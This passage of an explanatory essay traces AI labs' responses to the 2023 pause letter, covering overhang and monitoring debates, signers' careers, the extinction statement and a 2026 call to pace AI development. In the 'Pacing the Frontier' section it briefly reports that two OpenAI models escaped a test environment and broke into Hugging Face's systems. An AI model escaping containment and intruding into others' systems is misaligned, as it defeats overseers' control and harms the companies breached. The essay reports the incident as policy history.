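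OpenAI was open to slowing down in principle. In February 2023 it had suggested that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Its charter went further. Under a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Altman and FLI therefore disagreed mainly about when and how to slow down.

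### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft declined to comment when Fortune asked on 31 March. Two of its senior executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, later signed the statement on extinction risk, which did not mention a pause.

Fortune's early reports included no response from Meta. The company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, whose name someone had falsely added to the list of signers, disagreed with the letter's premise. According to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, LeCun was sure that there was a safe way to build AI and that developers would therefore build it that way. Hassabis objected that nobody yet knew how to do this, and that even if LeCun found a way, other people could still build AI unsafely. LeCun was not necessarily speaking for Meta, and neither were the three Meta employees who signed.

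### Hassabis on China and overhang

Hassabis refused to sign the letter, which three of his researchers had signed. In a later interview, he said he did not think a six-month moratorium would help. He argued that a pause by the signers alone would achieve nothing, because the whole world would have to stop, including China. He also asked who would have monitored it.

Hassabis thought a pause could make things worse by creating an overhang, a build-up of computing power and methods that could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when training resumed. He imagined chips and data centres improving throughout a ten-year moratorium, until a gifted programmer in a garage might own a computer as powerful as a data centre. He had some hope of managing the existing race because it had only a few leading developers, who all knew each other, but he thought the outcome after a long pause would depend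 on "random actors".

The size of an overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab can afford a training run of 100 units of computing power today, and that progress in chips doubles this amount every year. After a six-month pause, the lab could afford about 141 units. After a ten-year pause, it could afford 102,400 units, and it would have built no models in between to learn from.

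Hassabis's argument is therefore weak against a six-month pause, though it is strong against a ten-year one. Nearly three years passed between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so another six months between models would not have been unusual. The argument would have been stronger if the pause had gone on longer, which was a real possibility because six months was only FLI's minimum. Regulators could also have reduced the jump by raising a limit on computing power in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

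O'Callahan, the Google engineer who had signed, thought an overhang was unlikely to outweigh the benefits of a pause. He gave no figures, but he was probably right about a pause of six months.

O'Callahan also thought it very unlikely that a pause would let China overtake the rest of the world. Western-aligned countries led in training large models, controlled the manufacture and distribution of the most powerful AI chips, and had most of the best researchers. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to proceed carefully because, from what he had read, it was very averse to social disruption.

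This is a good answer to people who feared losing the race. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually sides with large technology companies, had warned that China would race ahead and argued that the United States should speed up instead. With the advantages O'Callahan listed, Western companies could probably have paused for six months without falling behind, though those advantages might not have lasted through a much longer pause.

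O'Callahan's answer works less well against Hassabis, who argued that a pause would not make the world safer if some developers kept going, not that China would win. Only O'Callahan's guess about Chinese caution addresses that argument, and it is the least certain part of his reply.

Hassabis's best objection concerned monitoring. FLI had not explained how to verify a pause, and O'Callahan did not discuss the problem in his post. But Hassabis's remark about a few leading developers who knew each other also supports a pause, because a small group is easier to monitor.

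### What happened to the signers

At least seven of the 18 company employees on the *List of Signatories in the Letter* were still with the same employer, or its successor, when they signed a later statement about AI. Five signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which has collected signatures since May 2023: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar of Google DeepMind, Nancy Chang of Google, and Jennifer Waldern of Microsoft. The other two are on akrolsmir's copy of the July 2026 list: O'Callahan of Google and, judging by his name, Gabriel Nunes of Meta.

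Signing evidently did not end the career of Kenton, who was leading a team at the company by 2026. Kumar may have been promoted, since he signed the pause letter as a research scientist and the extinction statement as a senior research scientist. O'Callahan had the same title in 2026 as in 2023.

These seven are not a representative group, because people who lost their jobs or decided never to sign anything again would be missing from the later lists. The lists also don't show how managers treated the signers, since a private warning or a word of support would not change anyone's job title. O'Callahan did not mention any reaction from Google in his post, but he wrote it less than a week after the letter came out.

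Google's staff had reason to be careful about public criticism. Kahn recalled that a paper on the dangers of large language models had contributed to the company's decision to fire Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Google maintained that she had resigned. Her case is only a loose parallel, because it concerned research she had done as a Google employee, while the signers of the pause letter acted in a personal capacity.

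### What the companies did next

On 20 April 2023, about three weeks after the letter's release, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research. In a note to staff about the merger, Hassabis, who was to lead the new unit, said they needed "to work with greater speed" and promised to build more capable and general AI "safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023).

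The merger was probably not a reaction to the letter. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai and two other executives had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", which suggests that the discussions began before the letter was published. But Google did not slow down in response to the letter, and the three DeepMind researchers who had signed it now worked for a unit created to speed up Google's research.

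In May, Google announced that it was training a model called Gemini, which it released that December as a competitor to GPT-4. FLI's threshold was too vague to determine whether this training would have broken the pause.

### The statement on extinction risk

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all signed it, although they had refused to sign the pause letter.

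Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he had kept the statement short partly because "people might object to small details" in a longer text. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail appealed to company leaders because it let them draw attention to the power of their technology without limiting their own options.

Hassabis gave a different reason for signing. He wanted credible people to oppose the idea, which he associated with LeCun, that there was no risk at all. This fits his objections to the pause letter, since he had never denied the danger, only that a pause would reduce it. He had thought hard about signing, and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits.

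Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar thus took the same side as their chief executive on one statement and the opposite side on the other. At least two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, also joined the center's list after the launch.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Company leaders had moved closer to the pause letter's position by the summer of 2026. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow AI development when necessary. Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

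"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It passed 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the executives who signed included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that do AI research and could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

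Unlike FLI in 2023, the signers did not yet ask any company to slow down, so people with very different opinions could sign. David Clyde, who worked on training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a near-term negotiated slowdown. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought pacing AI could do more harm than good but wanted any attempt to be well prepared.

Kenton, one of several people who signed both the pause letter and this statement, commented that the option to buy time would be "extremely useful" for AI safety research. He thought people could find ways to oversee advanced AI but needed more time to make those methods reliable. His reasoning in 2023 may have been similar, though he did not mention the earlier letter.

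The executives' position in 2026 was similar to Pichai's in 2023. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a passage of the statement about the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each lab might prefer a slower race but none could risk slowing down first.

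Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was not persuaded. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web. Pichai had faced essentially the same question on Hard Fork. The economist Christian Catalini also raised the objection about China again, asking why it would wait if American labs slowed down. The 2026 signers had a better answer than FLI had, because they wanted to develop ways to coordinate and check a slowdown before anyone attempted one, but they had not yet shown that China would take part.

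Meta's leadership was divided. On the day Zhao signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He said tightly controlling the technology would mean "abandoning our values".

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law could have made companies wary of discussing a joint pause in 2023. The legal risk became more concrete in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

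The lawsuit is only an allegation, and it came more than three years after the pause letter, so it is weak evidence of what company lawyers were thinking in 2023. Pichai's insistence on involving governments would fit with legal caution, because a government-imposed pause is not a private agreement. But Pichai did not mention antitrust law in the remarks Mollman quoted, and neither did Hassabis. Both had practical objections that explain their refusals well enough. Antitrust law also doesn't explain the companies' early silence well, since a company could have publicly rejected the pause without making any agreement with its competitors.
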